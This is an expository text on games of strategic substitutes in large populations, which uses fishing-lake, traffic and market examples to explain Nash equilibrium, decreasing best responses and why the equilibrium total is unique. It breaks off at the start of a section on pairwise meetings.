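# Strategic Substitutes in Population Games and the Convergence of Simple Learning to Nash Equilibrium

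## Many small players who respond to one total

A population game models many players who each choose an action, where no single player has much effect on the others but each player's payoff depends on what all of them do together. In road traffic, the usual example, each commuter's delay depends on how the other drivers spread themselves over the roads. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use such models. In games of strategic substitutes, a large family of population games, players want to do less of something when others do more of it. The central question about these games is whether players who know little about one another, and who adjust gradually to what they see, will reach the game's Nash equilibrium.

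### A lake and a thousand boats

Suppose a lake has a thousand boats, and each morning every owner decides whether to go fishing. A day's fishing costs 60 in fuel and time. Each boat's catch shrinks as more boats go out. If a fraction x of them do, each brings home fish worth 100 − 80x. An owner therefore earns 40 − 80x by going out and 0 by staying home.

The owners are the players, and their actions are going out and staying home. The payoff is the number an action earns, which is 40 − 80x for going out and 0 for staying home. The population state lists the share of owners using each action, x on the water and 1 − x at home. The total (or aggregate) is the single number through which the others affect a player's payoff. In this game the total is also x, so it carries the same information as the state. With more actions, the state is a longer list, but the total is still one number.

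A player's best response is any action that gives the highest payoff against what the others are doing. With 300 boats out, fishing earns 16, so the best response is to go out. With 700 out, fishing loses 16, so the best response is to stay home. With 500 out, both actions earn 0, so both are best responses.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which every action in use is a best response to that state. In the notation of Sandholm's (2015) handbook survey, *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, Fᵢ(x) is the payoff to action i in state x, and x* is an equilibrium if x*ᵢ > 0 implies Fᵢ(x*) ≥ Fⱼ(x*) for every other action j. On the lake, the only equilibrium is x = 1/2. With fewer boats out, owners at home could make money by going out, and with more, owners on the water lose money.

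At the equilibrium, x = 1/2, every owner earns 0 whether or not they fish, so the lake is worth nothing to any of them. If only a quarter of the boats went out, each would earn 20, but that wouldn't last because the owners still on shore would launch their boats too. Roemer's *A Public Ownership Resolution of the Tragedy of the Commons* describes a commonly owned lake in the same way. Each person plans their fishing taking the labour of the others as given, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. Economists regard Howard Scott Gordon's 1954 article on the fishery as a common-property resource as the seminal work on this subject, and *Building integrated models in environmental and natural resource economics* examines Gordon's model.

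Real fishers can come close to a state of this kind. In *Drivers of the Distribution of Fisher Effort at Lake Alaotra, Madagascar*, Wallace, Jones and colleagues (2016) studied a lake of 200 square kilometres on which more than 7,000 people fish, and interviewed fishers who work independently from dugout canoes. They looked at where people fish rather than whether they do, but the logic is the same because a good spot gets worse as more canoes crowd into it. Over 1,757 trips by 515 fishers, each location's share of the hours fished was in proportion to its share of the catch. An hour of fishing therefore brought in about as much in one place as in another, so an average fisher would have gained little by moving.

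Ecologists call this pattern the ideal free distribution, and *Mean Field Games and Ideal Free Distribution* treats it as a Nash equilibrium of a habitat-choice game in which all occupied places are equally good and no empty place is better. The match at Lake Alaotra was less exact when broken down by gear and location. Trap fishers followed the pattern more closely than gill-net fishers did, and the busiest spots deviated from it most. The fishing hours also left out travel time. The catch figures are pooled over a year and a half, so they show only the overall pattern. To learn how it changed, Wallace and colleagues interviewed some of the fishers again about a year later and asked whether they had added or dropped locations, and why.

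### Why nobody's own action counts

When 500 boats are out, one more raises x by 0.001 and lowers the value of every catch by 0.08. A very careful owner could take that into account. Population games remove this effect by assuming a continuum of players, one for each point on a line from 0 to 1. A single point has no length, so no player acting alone can change the total, though large groups can.

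With a continuum of players, each player can treat the total as a fixed number and choose the best action against it. Nobody has reason to fish less today to get others to fish less tomorrow, because nobody will notice. This mostly removes the threats, reputations and bargains that a theory of repeated play would otherwise have to include.

The idea came partly from traffic planning. David Schmeidler, who introduced games with a continuum of anonymous players in a 1973 paper, had worked on the problem in his doctoral dissertation at the Hebrew University while also working on a team that advised on transport in Tel Aviv. In *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler (2020) return to the guiding example of commuters who choose a bridge or tunnel into the city each day. They call it a metaphysical assumption that players guess correctly what everyone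 else will do. The assumption is more plausible here because all commuters need to guess the same thing, the overall distribution of traffic, and, more importantly in their view, because traffic is much the same from day to day.

Every real population is finite, so it matters how much the continuum model distorts. *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Drivers choose between a wide road and a narrow one. Travel time on the wide road equals the share of drivers using it, and travel time on the narrow road is twice the share using that road. With a continuum of drivers, the times are equal when a third take the narrow road, and every trip then takes 2/3.

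Now suppose there are n drivers and each picks the narrow road with probability 1/3. The expected time is (2n + 4)/(3n) on the narrow road and (2n + 1)/(3n) on the wide one. The times differ because a driver's own car now adds to the traffic, and it slows the narrow road more. A driver who keeps to the one-third rule expects a trip of (2n + 2)/(3n), so a driver could save at most 1/(3n) by always taking the wide road. With 300 drivers, that is about a sixth of one per cent of the trip.

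So the continuum answer is very nearly right for 300 drivers, and it gets better as n grows. But Chen and colleagues also construct a large game whose finite versions do not approach the continuum outcome. To rule out such cases, they need a mild continuity condition, which holds whenever the players come in finitely many types. The continuum answer is also less reliable when there are few players, because each player's effect on the total is too big to ignore.

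### The running example

Boats that either go out or stay home give a game with two actions. For working out how behaviour moves over time, it is handier to let each player choose an amount. Suppose that every owner now chooses how long to fish, a number a ≥ 0, and let m be the mean of these choices over the whole population. The payoff is

a(1 − s·m) − a²/2.

The first term is the value of the fish. Each unit of fishing is worth 1 on an empty lake, and that value falls by s for each unit increase in the mean. The second term is the owner's tiredness, which grows faster than the hours fished. The constant s is the steepness of the response, as the next step shows.

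Take m as fixed, as the continuum allows, and look for the best a. One more small unit of fishing adds 1 − s·m in fish and costs a in effort, so the slope of the payoff in a is 1 − s·m − a. It falls steadily as a rises. If 1 − s·m is positive, the payoff peaks where the slope is zero, at a = 1 − s·m. If 1 − s·m is zero or negative, even the first minute of fishing isn't worth having, and the best choice is 0. Both cases fit in one formula:

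b(m) = max(0, 1 − s·m).

When the mean rises by one unit the best response falls by s, until it reaches zero and can fall no further.

Finding the equilibrium takes one more observation. Every player faces the same m and has exactly one best response to it, so in equilibrium all of them choose the same amount, and the mean must equal that amount. The condition is m = b(m). The mean can't be zero, because on an empty lake everyone would want to fish one unit. So m = 1 − s·m, which gives

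m* = 1/(1 + s).

For s = 2 the equilibrium mean is 1/3, because when m = 1/3 a unit of fishing is worth 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and each owner then wants to fish 1/3. A weaker response, s = 1/2, gives a mean of 2/3. On a graph, b(m) is a line that starts at height 1 and slopes downward, and m* is where it meets the diagonal. A falling curve can meet the rising diagonal only once, and the general proof of uniqueness uses the same idea.

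The right total is necessary for equilibrium but not sufficient. In the example, suppose that half the owners fish 2/3 of a unit and the other half don't fish at all. The mean is 1/3, the equilibrium total for s = 2, but this state is not an equilibrium. Every owner's best choice against a mean of 1/3 is 1/3, so the first half are fishing too much and the second half too little.

As on the first lake, the owners could do better by agreement. At s = 2, each owner gets 1/18 in equilibrium. If they all fished only 1/5, each would get 1/10, the most that any common amount can yield. But an owner's best response to a mean of 1/5 is 3/5, so the agreement would need something outside the game to enforce it.

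### How would anyone get there?

Anyone with the payoff formula can find m* in two lines of algebra, but an owner doesn't have the formula and knows only yesterday's catch and roughly how crowded the lake was.

The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't explain how players reach one. *Nash Equilibrium*, a chapter of an introductory textbook (Osborne, 2004), describes an equilibrium as a steady state among experienced players, in which nobody has a reason to change. Osborne points out that an experimenter therefore can't use the theory to determine whether 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds of play are enough for people's expectations to become coordinated.

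John Nash saw that the equilibrium concept would benefit from an interpretation, and gave two in the closing pages of his 1950 doctoral thesis. He published neither elsewhere, as Harold Kuhn remarked at the Nobel seminar of December 1994, written up as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). In the first, which Nash called "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation", the players face the game once, understand it fully and reason their way to the equilibrium. The second is the mass-action interpretation, which the economist Jörgen Weibull took up at the same seminar. Large populations play the game repeatedly, and the participants needn't know its structure or be good at complicated reasoning. They only "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages" of the actions open to them. If they learn which actions have the highest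 payoffs, they will use only those, and a population that uses only its best actions is in equilibrium.

Nash assumed that each action already has a stable average frequency in the population. Equilibrium then follows almost at once, but the argument doesn't show whether the frequencies ever become stable when everybody is reacting to everybody else. An owner on the shore, or an economist watching, would want to know that, and the study of learning in population games begins with this question.

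Answering that requires an account of how people change what they do. Sandholm builds it from two assumptions, inertia and myopia. Inertia means that players reconsider only now and then. Myopia means that when they do, they respond to current conditions without forecasting what others will do next. Each assumption makes the other more reasonable. If most people rarely change, what works today will probably work tomorrow, and there is little point in forecasting. Simple learning, or myopic adjustment, means any rule by which players react to current or past play without predicting how others will react in turn. An owner might respond to yesterday's crowd or to the average crowd over the season. An owner who stays home tomorrow because she expects today's empty lake to draw a crowd is forecasting, so she is not following a simple learning rule.

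Weibull pointed out that if people only copy actions already in use, a population can settle at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. On a lake where nobody has ever fished, there is nobody to copy, so nobody starts, however many fish there are. Other rules let players find unused actions. In the best-response dynamic, for example, players get chances to revise at random moments and then switch to a best response to the current state. *Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities with Best Response Dynamics* (2024) lists several classes of games in which this process provably leads to Nash equilibria. Sandholm shows that in other games, dynamics of this general type can cycle or become chaotic.

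Individual revisions are random, but in a large population the randomness mostly averages out. Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that, over any fixed stretch of time, the probability that the population stays within any given distance of a smooth, predictable path approaches one as the number of players grows. This doesn't hold over unlimited time, because a finite population with random revisions may eventually reach any state.

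With strategic substitutes, players can overshoot when they all respond to the same total. Owners who see an empty lake all want to go out, and if they all do, they see a full lake the next morning.

When players respond to a single total and do less as it rises, there is only one equilibrium total. Simple adjustment reaches it if few enough players revise at a time or if they respond to the average of all past play. Decreasing best responses alone don't guarantee convergence, because steep responses that come all at once or too late can keep the total oscillating forever. The result can also fail when payoffs depend on more than one total.

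## What strategic substitutes are, and what they are confused with

Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the term strategic substitutes, along with its opposite, strategic complements, in a 1985 article on companies that compete in more than one market. Suppose a dairy is the only seller of milk in one town and shares a second town with a rival. Its plant is close to capacity, so each extra litre costs more to produce than the one before. If the dairy sells more in the first town, supplying the second becomes more expensive, so it sells less there. If the rival responds by selling more, the expansion is less profitable than it looked. If the rival also cuts back, the price in the second town rises and the expansion is more profitable than it looked.

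The working-paper version, *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), explains a rival's reaction by its marginal profitability, the extra profit from playing slightly more aggressively (selling a little more or charging a little less). Firms compete in strategic substitutes if more aggressive play by one lowers the marginal profitability of the others, and in strategic complements if it raises it. Earlier studies of how firms keep newcomers out looked at the newcomers' total profits and always concluded that firms would build excess capacity. Looking at established competitors' marginal profits gives a different answer for strategic complements, where firms invest too little in fixed costs. Most misunderstandings of strategic substitutes also come from confusing the level of a payoff with its slope.

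### Three versions of the definition

A player who chooses a when the total is m gets payoff u(a, m). In the simplest definition, actions are strategic substitutes if the player's best a falls or stays the same when m rises. Roy and Sabarwal (2010) use this definition in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes*.

Another version uses calculus. The slope of the payoff in the player's own action is ∂u/∂a, and the actions are strategic substitutes if this slope falls as the total rises:

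∂²u/∂a∂m ≤ 0.

This negative cross-derivative makes no sense for boats that either go out or stay home, because there is no slope to take. For actions that come in steps, the matching condition is decreasing differences. Take any two actions a′ > a and any two totals m′ > m. Then

u(a′, m′) − u(a, m′) ≤ u(a′, m) − u(a, m),

so the gain from stepping up to the larger action shrinks, or at least doesn't grow, as the total rises.

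The running example satisfies all three. Its best response, max(0, 1 − s·m), falls and then stays at zero. The slope of its payoff, 1 − s·m − a, falls by s for each unit of m, so the cross-derivative is −s. If m rises by d, the gain from fishing a′ instead of a shrinks by s·d·(a′ − a). On the lake with a thousand boats, the gain from going out instead of staying home is 40 − 80x, which falls as x rises.

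For smooth payoffs, a negative cross-derivative and decreasing differences are the same condition. Integrating the cross-derivative over actions from a to a′ and totals from m to m′ gives the change in the gain from raising one's action from a to a′ as the total rises from m to m′.

Decreasing differences also imply a falling best response. Let a be the only best response to m, and a′ the only best response to a higher total m′. Suppose a′ were larger than a. Moving from a to a′ raises the payoff at m′, so by decreasing differences it raises the payoff at least as much at m. That contradicts a being the best response to m, so a′ can't be larger than a. If several actions tie for best, the same argument works for the largest of them and for the smallest. This is a simple case of a theorem by Donald Topkis, which Yildiz (2024) proves in *Supermodular Games*, a lecture for MIT students.

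The converse is false. If we multiply the whole fishing payoff with s = 2 by 1 + 4m, so that both fish and fatigue count for more on a crowded lake, the best response to each mean stays the same, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number can't change which action is best. But the gain from fishing 0.1 of a unit instead of nothing now rises from 0.095 on an empty lake to 0.105 when the mean is 0.1, even though the best response falls from 1 to 0.8.

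The direction of the best response depends on the sign of each gain, which the scaling does not change. Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon found the exact condition, which Yildiz also covers. Adapted to substitutes, it says that if a larger action beats a smaller one at some total, it must also do so at every lower total. This is necessary and sufficient for the best response to fall as the total rises, whichever actions are available.

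The payoff also determines how steeply the best response falls. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, give its slope as minus the cross-derivative divided by the second derivative in the player's own action. In the running example, this is −(−s)/(−1) = −s. If tiredness grew twice as fast, with a² in place of a²/2, the slope would be −s/2. The slope therefore depends both on how strongly the crowd affects the value of fishing and on how quickly extra effort becomes less worthwhile to the player.

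### Harming others and changing what they do

An externality is an effect of one person's action on other people's payoffs. Cooper and John call this a spillover and distinguish it from strategic substitutes and complements, which concern how one person's action changes other people's best actions.

Pollution can harm everyone without changing anybody's best action. Suppose each household in a valley burns an amount a of wood, and the smoke from the whole valley costs every household half the mean amount burned. The payoff is a − a²/2 − m/2. The slope in a is 1 − a, with no m in it, so every household burns 1 whatever the neighbours do, and everyone ends up with a payoff of 0. If they all burned 1/2, each would get 1/8. The valley has a tragedy of the commons but no problem of learning, because nobody needs to know what anyone else is doing. (Since the definitions allow "no more" as well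 as "less", a flat response technically counts as strategic substitutes and as strategic complements at once.)

Contributions to a public good can be strategic substitutes even though they help other people. Suppose households drain standing water to keep mosquitoes down. A household that drains a, where the average neighbour drains m, gets a benefit of (a + m) − (a + m)²/2, which levels off when a + m reaches 1, and loses a/4 to effort. Its best response is 3/4 − m, or 0 if m is larger than 3/4. Each neighbour's work makes the household better off but gives it less reason to drain. In equilibrium everyone drains 3/8, although they would all be better off at 7/16. These households drain too little, whereas the owners on the lake fish too much, but both groups respond to a higher total by doing less, which is what matters for how behaviour adjusts.

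Actions that are strategic complements can also harm other players. When the front rows at a concert stand up, the people behind them see less and have more reason to stand.

In work on population games, "self-defeating externalities" refers to yet another property, which compares how payoffs change when players switch between strategies.

### Substitute goods

Shoppers treat butter and margarine as substitutes if a higher butter price makes them buy more margarine. This doesn't determine how the firms selling them respond to each other.

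Suppose two firms produce such goods at no cost, and firm 1 sells 1 − p₁ + p₂/2 when the prices are p₁ and p₂. Its profit is p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂/2), which is highest at p₁ = 1/2 + p₂/4. Firm 1 therefore charges more when its rival does, so the prices are strategic complements. Now suppose the same firms face the same demand but choose quantities q₁ and q₂, which they sell at whatever prices clear the market. Solving the two demand equations for prices gives p₁ = 2 − (4/3)q₁ − (2/3)q₂, and firm 1's best quantity is 3/4 − q₂/4. Firm 1 therefore produces less when its rival produces more, so the quantities are strategic substitutes.

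Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, call price competition between substitute goods a classic example of a game with strategic complements, though they add that some of these pricing games don't have strategic complements. They also cite evidence from Belgian manufacturing that large firms strongly match their competitors' prices and small firms don't.

Quantities can be strategic substitutes or complements, depending on the demand curve. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price P(Q), where Q = q₁ + q₂. Selling one more unit earns firm 1 the price P but lowers the price of every unit it already sells, so its marginal revenue is P + q₁P′. If firm 2 sells one more unit, firm 1's marginal revenue changes by P′ + q₁P″. When demand is linear, P″ is zero and P′ is negative, so this change is negative and the outputs are strategic substitutes.

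*Multimarket Oligopoly* mentions demand with constant elasticity, where a one per cent rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage, as a case of complements. The simplest such curve is P = 1/Q. When the rival produces more, firm 1's marginal revenue changes at the rate (q₁ − q₂)/Q³, which is positive if firm 1 is the larger firm and negative if it is the smaller. The rival's extra unit lowers the price, which discourages firm 1, but it also makes the price less sensitive to firm 1's own output, and a firm with more sales gains more from that. If each unit costs 1 to make, firm 1's best output is √q₂ − q₂, which is 0.16 when the rival sells 0.04, 0.25 when the rival sells 0.25, and 0.16 when the rival sells 0.64. So one firm can treat the other's output as a complement while the other treats it as a substitute, in the same market.

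### Hawks, doves and common standards

In an anti-coordination game, players want to act differently from one another. The standard example is the hawk-dove game, in which two animals compete for food worth 2. Hawks fight for it and doves don't. Two doves share the food, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks injure each other so badly that each loses 1 on average.

| Payoff to | meeting a hawk | meeting a dove |
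|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| a dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share x of a large population plays hawk and animals meet at random, a hawk earns 2 − 3x on average and a dove earns 1 − x. Playing hawk instead of dove therefore gains 1 − 2x. In the lake example, going out gained 40 − 80x, which is forty times as much, so the equilibrium is again x = 1/2. In a single population with two actions, then, anti-coordination of this kind is the same as strategic substitutes. The game behaves differently when two separate groups play it against each other.

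With more than two actions, people can prefer less crowded choices without those choices being strategic substitutes. Substitutes and complements require actions that run from low to high. People choosing among three beaches may all want the emptiest one, but no beach is a higher action than another, so it makes no sense to ask whether a larger total leads anyone to choose less.

Adopting a common standard follows the opposite pattern. Suppose that switching to a new type of plug costs 40 and is worth 100x when a share x of the population has switched. The gain from switching, 100x − 40, rises with x, so the more people switch, the more the rest want to. The game has equilibria at x = 0, x = 0.4 and x = 1. At x = 0.4 everyone is indifferent, but if the share rises slightly, everyone wants to switch, whereas a few extra boats on the lake give some owners a reason to go home.

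Everyone gets 60 if all have switched and 0 if nobody has. Cooper and John call it a coordination failure when a population is stuck at the worse equilibrium, because a joint move would help everyone but no individual has a reason to go first. They also show that several equilibria in which everyone acts alike can exist only if actions are complements over some range. Complements alone don't guarantee several such equilibria, because the best response must also rise at least one for one with others' actions somewhere.

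### Why the theory of complements does not carry over

Economists know more about games with complements, which they study under the name supermodular games. Much of that theory rests on one argument. If every player starts at the lowest possible action and all switch to a best response at once, each action rises or stays put. Higher actions by others raise a player's best response, so actions keep rising or staying put in later rounds. Because the actions have an upper limit, the process converges, and if payoffs are continuous it converges to an equilibrium. This is the smallest equilibrium, because the path starts below every equilibrium and a rising best response can't carry it past one. The same process started from the highest actions descends to the largest equilibrium. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) traces one-directional paths of this kind back at least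 to Topkis in 1979.

The climb also occurs with a continuum of players in a search model by Peter Diamond, which Yildiz uses in his lecture. Each person puts effort a into finding trading partners and gets a·g(m) − a²/2, where g is an increasing function and m is the average effort of the others. (Yildiz also multiplies the first term by the value of a match, which is 1 here.) This is the fishing payoff with g(m) in place of 1 − s·m, and the best response is g(m). If g(m) = 3m² − 2m³, the equilibria are 0, 1/2 and 1. From a mean of 0.6, repeated best responses give 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90, rising towards 1. From 0.4, they give 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20, falling towards 0.

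In the fishing example, by contrast, the means alternate above and below the equilibrium. With s = 1/2 and an initially empty lake, they are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, and the equilibrium is 2/3. They alternate because the best response is decreasing, so a low total leads to a high one, which leads to a low one.

Roy and Sabarwal (2007) also show, in *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set*, that in a game with strategic substitutes no equilibrium can lie above another. If every player did at least as much in equilibrium y as in equilibrium x, and some did more, then falling best responses would have every player doing no more in y than in x, which is a contradiction. Take the mosquito example with just two households, each responding to the other with 3/4 − m. In equilibrium, either household can do all the draining, or they can do 3/8 each. Moving between these equilibria always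 means that one household does more and the other less, so there is no smallest equilibrium for play to climb to.

Outside changes also have different effects under substitutes and complements. Suppose s = 2 and the value of each unit of fish on an empty lake rises from 1 to 1.3. If the mean stayed the same, each owner would fish 0.3 more. But everyone's extra fishing crowds the lake, so the equilibrium mean rises by only 0.1. In Cooper and John's general formula, the change in the mean is the individual response divided by one minus the slope of the best response, which is −2 here. Under complements with a slope of +1/2, the mean would have risen by 0.6.

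When players are unequal, the crowding effect can outweigh a player's own incentive to do more. Roy and Sabarwal (2010) give an example in which two firms sell the same product and split a subsidy on each unit. A firm that gets less than a third of the subsidy produces less than before, because its rival's expansion lowers the price by more than the subsidy lowers the firm's costs.

The difference matters most for learning. With complements, Vives and Vravosinos note, a single equilibrium guarantees that best-response adjustment reaches it from anywhere. It also guarantees that the game is dominance solvable, meaning that only the equilibrium remains if players keep ruling out strategies that can never be worth playing. For substitutes, *A fixed point characterization of the dominancesolvability of lattice games* (2007) proves that one equilibrium isn't enough. The best response applied twice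 must also leave only one point unchanged. The fishing example with s = 2 fails this test. Its only equilibrium mean is 1/3, but 0 leads to 1 and 1 leads back to 0, so applying the response twice leaves 0, 1/3 and 1 all unchanged. Roy and Sabarwal (2012) give a convenient check in *Characterizing Stability Properties in Games with Strategic Substitutes*. If the best-response path that starts from everyone's lowest action converges, then every adaptive process in a broad class converges to the same equilibrium.

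In special cases, reversing the order of some players' actions turns a game of substitutes into a game of complements, so the theory of complements applies. In a game between two firms, for example, suppose producing less counts as a higher action for firm 2. When firm 1 produces more, firm 2 produces less, which is now a higher action, so the game is one of complements. Yildiz states that no reordering does this with three or more firms choosing quantities. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, explains why for games with two actions. Exactly one player in every pair who affect each other must have their actions reversed. This is impossible if three players all affect one another, because two of them will always be both reversed or both unreversed. No relabelling therefore works on a lake where a thousand boats all crowd one another.

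## Why there is only one equilibrium total

Games of strategic substitutes can have several equilibria. The game between the two households that drain standing water to control mosquitoes has three. But when a large population responds to a single total, there is only one equilibrium total, and the proof takes a few lines.

### A falling curve and a rising line

Let B(m), the population's response to a total m, be the mean action when every player chooses a best response to m. In the running example, B(m) = b(m). As there, an equilibrium total is an m with B(m) = m. These are the points where the curve B meets the 45-degree line.

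Suppose there were two equilibrium totals, m₁ and a larger one, m₂. Then B(m₁) = m₁ and B(m₂) = m₂, so the population would do more in response to the larger total. With strategic substitutes it never does more in response to a larger total, so there can't be two.

When players have tied best responses, B(m) can take several values. The argument that decreasing differences make best responses fall still holds for every tie if the gain from a larger action strictly falls as the total rises. No player then has a best response to m₂ above any of their best responses to m₁, and the same is true of the means.

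Uniqueness can fail if the gain from fishing merely doesn't rise as more boats go out. Suppose fishing earns nothing however many boats are out. Then every owner is indifferent about going out, so any share of boats from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium total.

The proof is familiar from markets. Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni (2009), in *Expectational coordination in simple economic contexts*, use the example of farmers who decide how much to plant before they know the price. If the price is 1 − s·m when the mean amount planted is m, and planting an amount a costs a²/2, then a farmer's payoff is a(1 − s·m) − a²/2, the same as the fishing payoff. Each farmer plants until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for, so the equilibrium is where supply meets demand, and there is only one such point because the supply curve rises and the demand curve falls.

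A falling curve also crosses the 45-degree line from above. *Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2020) shows that, in games where players choose a number, crossing from above is the condition for an equilibrium to be statically stable, apart from borderline cases. Roughly, this means that players want to do less when the total is slightly above the equilibrium and more when it is slightly below. Static stability depends only on the direction of these incentives, not on how fast players act on them. With s = 2, the incentives always point towards 1/3, but a population that revises all at once can still jump between 0 and 1.

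### Why the curve can't jump over the line

A falling response curve can't cross the 45-degree line twice, but it might jump past the line without meeting it. On the lake with a thousand boats, the response drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2, and the line passes through the middle of the drop. There is an equilibrium only because owners are indifferent at x = 1/2, so any share of them can go out and the possible responses fill the gap.

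The same thing happens whenever actions lie within fixed limits and payoffs change continuously with the player's action and the total. Let m* be the point where the curve passes from above the line to below it. At totals just under m*, the population's response is at least as large as the total. Because payoffs are continuous, any limit of best responses to totals approaching m* is a best response to m* itself. So the population has a possible response to m* that is at least m*, and the same reasoning from the other side gives one that is at most m*. If these differ, some players are indifferent, and the mean is exactly m* if the right fraction of them choose each way. Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni take the full existence theorem, which also covers several totals at once, from a 1992 paper by Rath.

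Without continuity the equilibrium can disappear. Suppose a warden fines every boat whenever more than half of them are out, so that fishing earns 10 up to that point and loses 10 beyond it. In a continuum of owners, everyone at home wants to go out if x is 1/2 or less, and everyone on the water wants to go home if x is more than 1/2. Nobody is ever indifferent, so no split can fill the gap. (With a thousand real boats there would be an equilibrium at 500, because the owner of the 501st would see that launching it brings the fine.)

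### Players who differ

The argument also holds when players differ. B(m) is then the mean of their individual response curves, and if none of those curves rises, their mean doesn't rise either.

Suppose s = 2, and fish on an empty lake are worth 1 per unit to half the owners and 0.4 to the other half, who live further from the market. The first group responds with 1 − 2m and the second with 0.4 − 2m, and neither goes below zero. The population's response starts at 0.7 and falls by 2 for each unit of m until m = 0.2, where the distant owners stop fishing. After that it falls by 1 for each unit and meets the line at m = 1/4, where the nearby owners fish 1/2 and the distant ones don't fish.

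The equilibrium total can be unique even if some players do more when others do more. Suppose three quarters of the owners respond with 1 − 2m and the rest copy the average and fish m. For totals up to 1/2, the population's response is 0.75 − 1.25m, which meets the line at m = 1/3. Above 1/2 only the copiers fish, and the curve rises by a quarter of a unit for each unit of m, so it never gets back to the line. That is less than the one-for-one slope that Cooper and John require for a second crossing. Uniqueness therefore doesn't require a falling curve, though that is usually the easiest condition to check.

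The diagram also shows which way the total moves when costs change. Suppose fishing becomes more expensive, so that every owner's response to any given total falls or stays the same. If the new equilibrium total m′ were higher than the old one m, the old response to m′ would be at most the old response to m, which is m. The new response to m′ is no higher than the old response to m′, so it would also be at most m. But the new response to m′ is m′ itself, so m′ can't be higher than m. On the lake with a thousand boats, for instance, raising the cost of a day's fishing from 60 to 68 lowers the share of boats going out from 0.5 to 0.4.

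### Who does what

Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni show that every Nash equilibrium produces exactly one total, and that every equilibrium total comes from at least one Nash equilibrium. Many Nash equilibria may produce the same total. On the lake with a thousand boats, the equilibrium total is 500 boats, but it can be any 500, because every owner earns 0 whether or not their boat goes out.

With more than two actions, the equilibrium total may not even determine how many players use each action, as it does with two. Suppose each owner can fish any amount a from 0 to 1, and tiredness lowers the payoff by a/3 instead of a²/2, so it grows in proportion to the amount fished. At s = 2 the payoff is a(2/3 − 2m), which is zero for every a when m = 1/3. Any distribution of amounts with a mean of 1/3 is then an equilibrium. For example, everyone may fish 1/3, or a third of the owners may fish a full unit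 while the rest stay home. This can't happen in the running example, where tiredness grows faster than the amount fished and each owner therefore has exactly one best response.

Differences between players can also determine who does what. Suppose the cost of a day's fishing varies evenly from 40 to 80 across the thousand owners, instead of being 60 for everyone. When a share x of the boats is out, each catch is worth 100 − 80x, so the owners with costs below that go out. They make up a share 1.5 − 2x of all owners, which must equal x in equilibrium, so x = 1/2. The total is the same as before, but now the owners with costs below 60 fish and the others stay home. The owners who fish now also make a profit, which is almost 20 a day for those with the lowest costs.

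In *Strict Nash Equilibria in Non-Atomic Games with Strict Single Crossing in Players*, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2016) prove a general result of this kind. They assume a continuum of players who can be ordered so that if one player is willing to take a larger action over a smaller one, everyone higher in the order strictly prefers the larger one. On the lake, the order runs from the most expensive boat to the cheapest. If an owner with a cost of 60 is willing to go out, an owner with a cost of 59 strictly prefers to. For any two actions, then, at most one player can be indifferent, and a single player in a continuum has no weight. They extend this to large sets of actions and conclude that, in every equilibrium, almost everyone has exactly one best response and players higher in the order take higher actions.

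Their theorem doesn't establish how many equilibria there are. But if the equilibrium total is unique and almost everyone has a single best response to it, then almost everyone's action is also determined.

The result fails if many players are exactly alike. If a tenth of the owners have a cost of exactly 60, with the rest divided equally above and below, half of that tenth must go out, and it doesn't matter which half. Very small differences in cost are enough to determine who goes out, but the share of owners who want to fish then responds sharply to the number of boats on the water. With costs spread evenly between 40 and 80, one more boat in a hundred reduces that share by 2 percentage points. With costs between 59 and 61, it reduces it by 40 percentage points.

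### More than one total

The proof assumes that no player can move the total, that everyone responds to the same total, and that the population's response falls as that total rises. Switching to a new plug violates the third assumption, which is why that game has three equilibria.

The other two fail when there are only two owners. Suppose that when one fishes an amount a, the other responds by fishing 1 − 2a, or 0 if that is negative. Then it is an equilibrium for both to fish 1/3, and also for one to fish 1 and the other 0. The mean is 1/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Two large groups that respond to each other, or neighbours on a network, can have several equilibria for a similar reason.

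A single large population can have several equilibria if payoffs depend on two totals. Suppose people fish in the morning and in the evening, and fish disturbed in one session are still hiding in the next. The best amount of fishing in each session is 1 minus twice the mean amount in the other, or zero if that is negative. In equilibrium, everyone may fish 1/3 in each session, or 1 in the morning and none in the evening, or the reverse. The best amount in each session falls as mean fishing in the other rises, but total fishing time is 2/3 in the first equilibrium and 1 in the other two.

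This is consistent with Roy and Sabarwal's theorem that no equilibrium can lie above another in a game with strategic substitutes. The morning equilibrium has more morning fishing but less evening fishing than the others. If the state is a single number, any two states can be ranked, so by the theorem there can be at most one equilibrium.

Some games with many totals still have a unique outcome. In a crowding game, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others choose it, and falls as that number grows. People choosing among three beaches play such a game if they care only about how crowded their own beach is. Small crowding games often have several equilibria, but *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (Milchtaich, 2000) proves that large ones always have unique equilibrium payoffs and, apart from exceptional cases, a single equilibrium.

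Suppose visitors are all alike and there are two equilibria, with visitors happier in the second. Every beach in use in the second would then be better than any beach was in the first, so it would have to be less crowded than before. But then the beaches would hold fewer people in total, which is impossible because the number of visitors is fixed. The argument doesn't carry over to all road networks, because one trip can use several congested roads. Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, notes that traffic there need not have a unique equilibrium if drivers differ in their costs.

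### Meeting in pairs

In many situations people don't face the whole population at once but meet others one at a time. Suppose players choose how hard to push, 0, 1 or 2, and then meet a random member of a large population. Their payoffs are:

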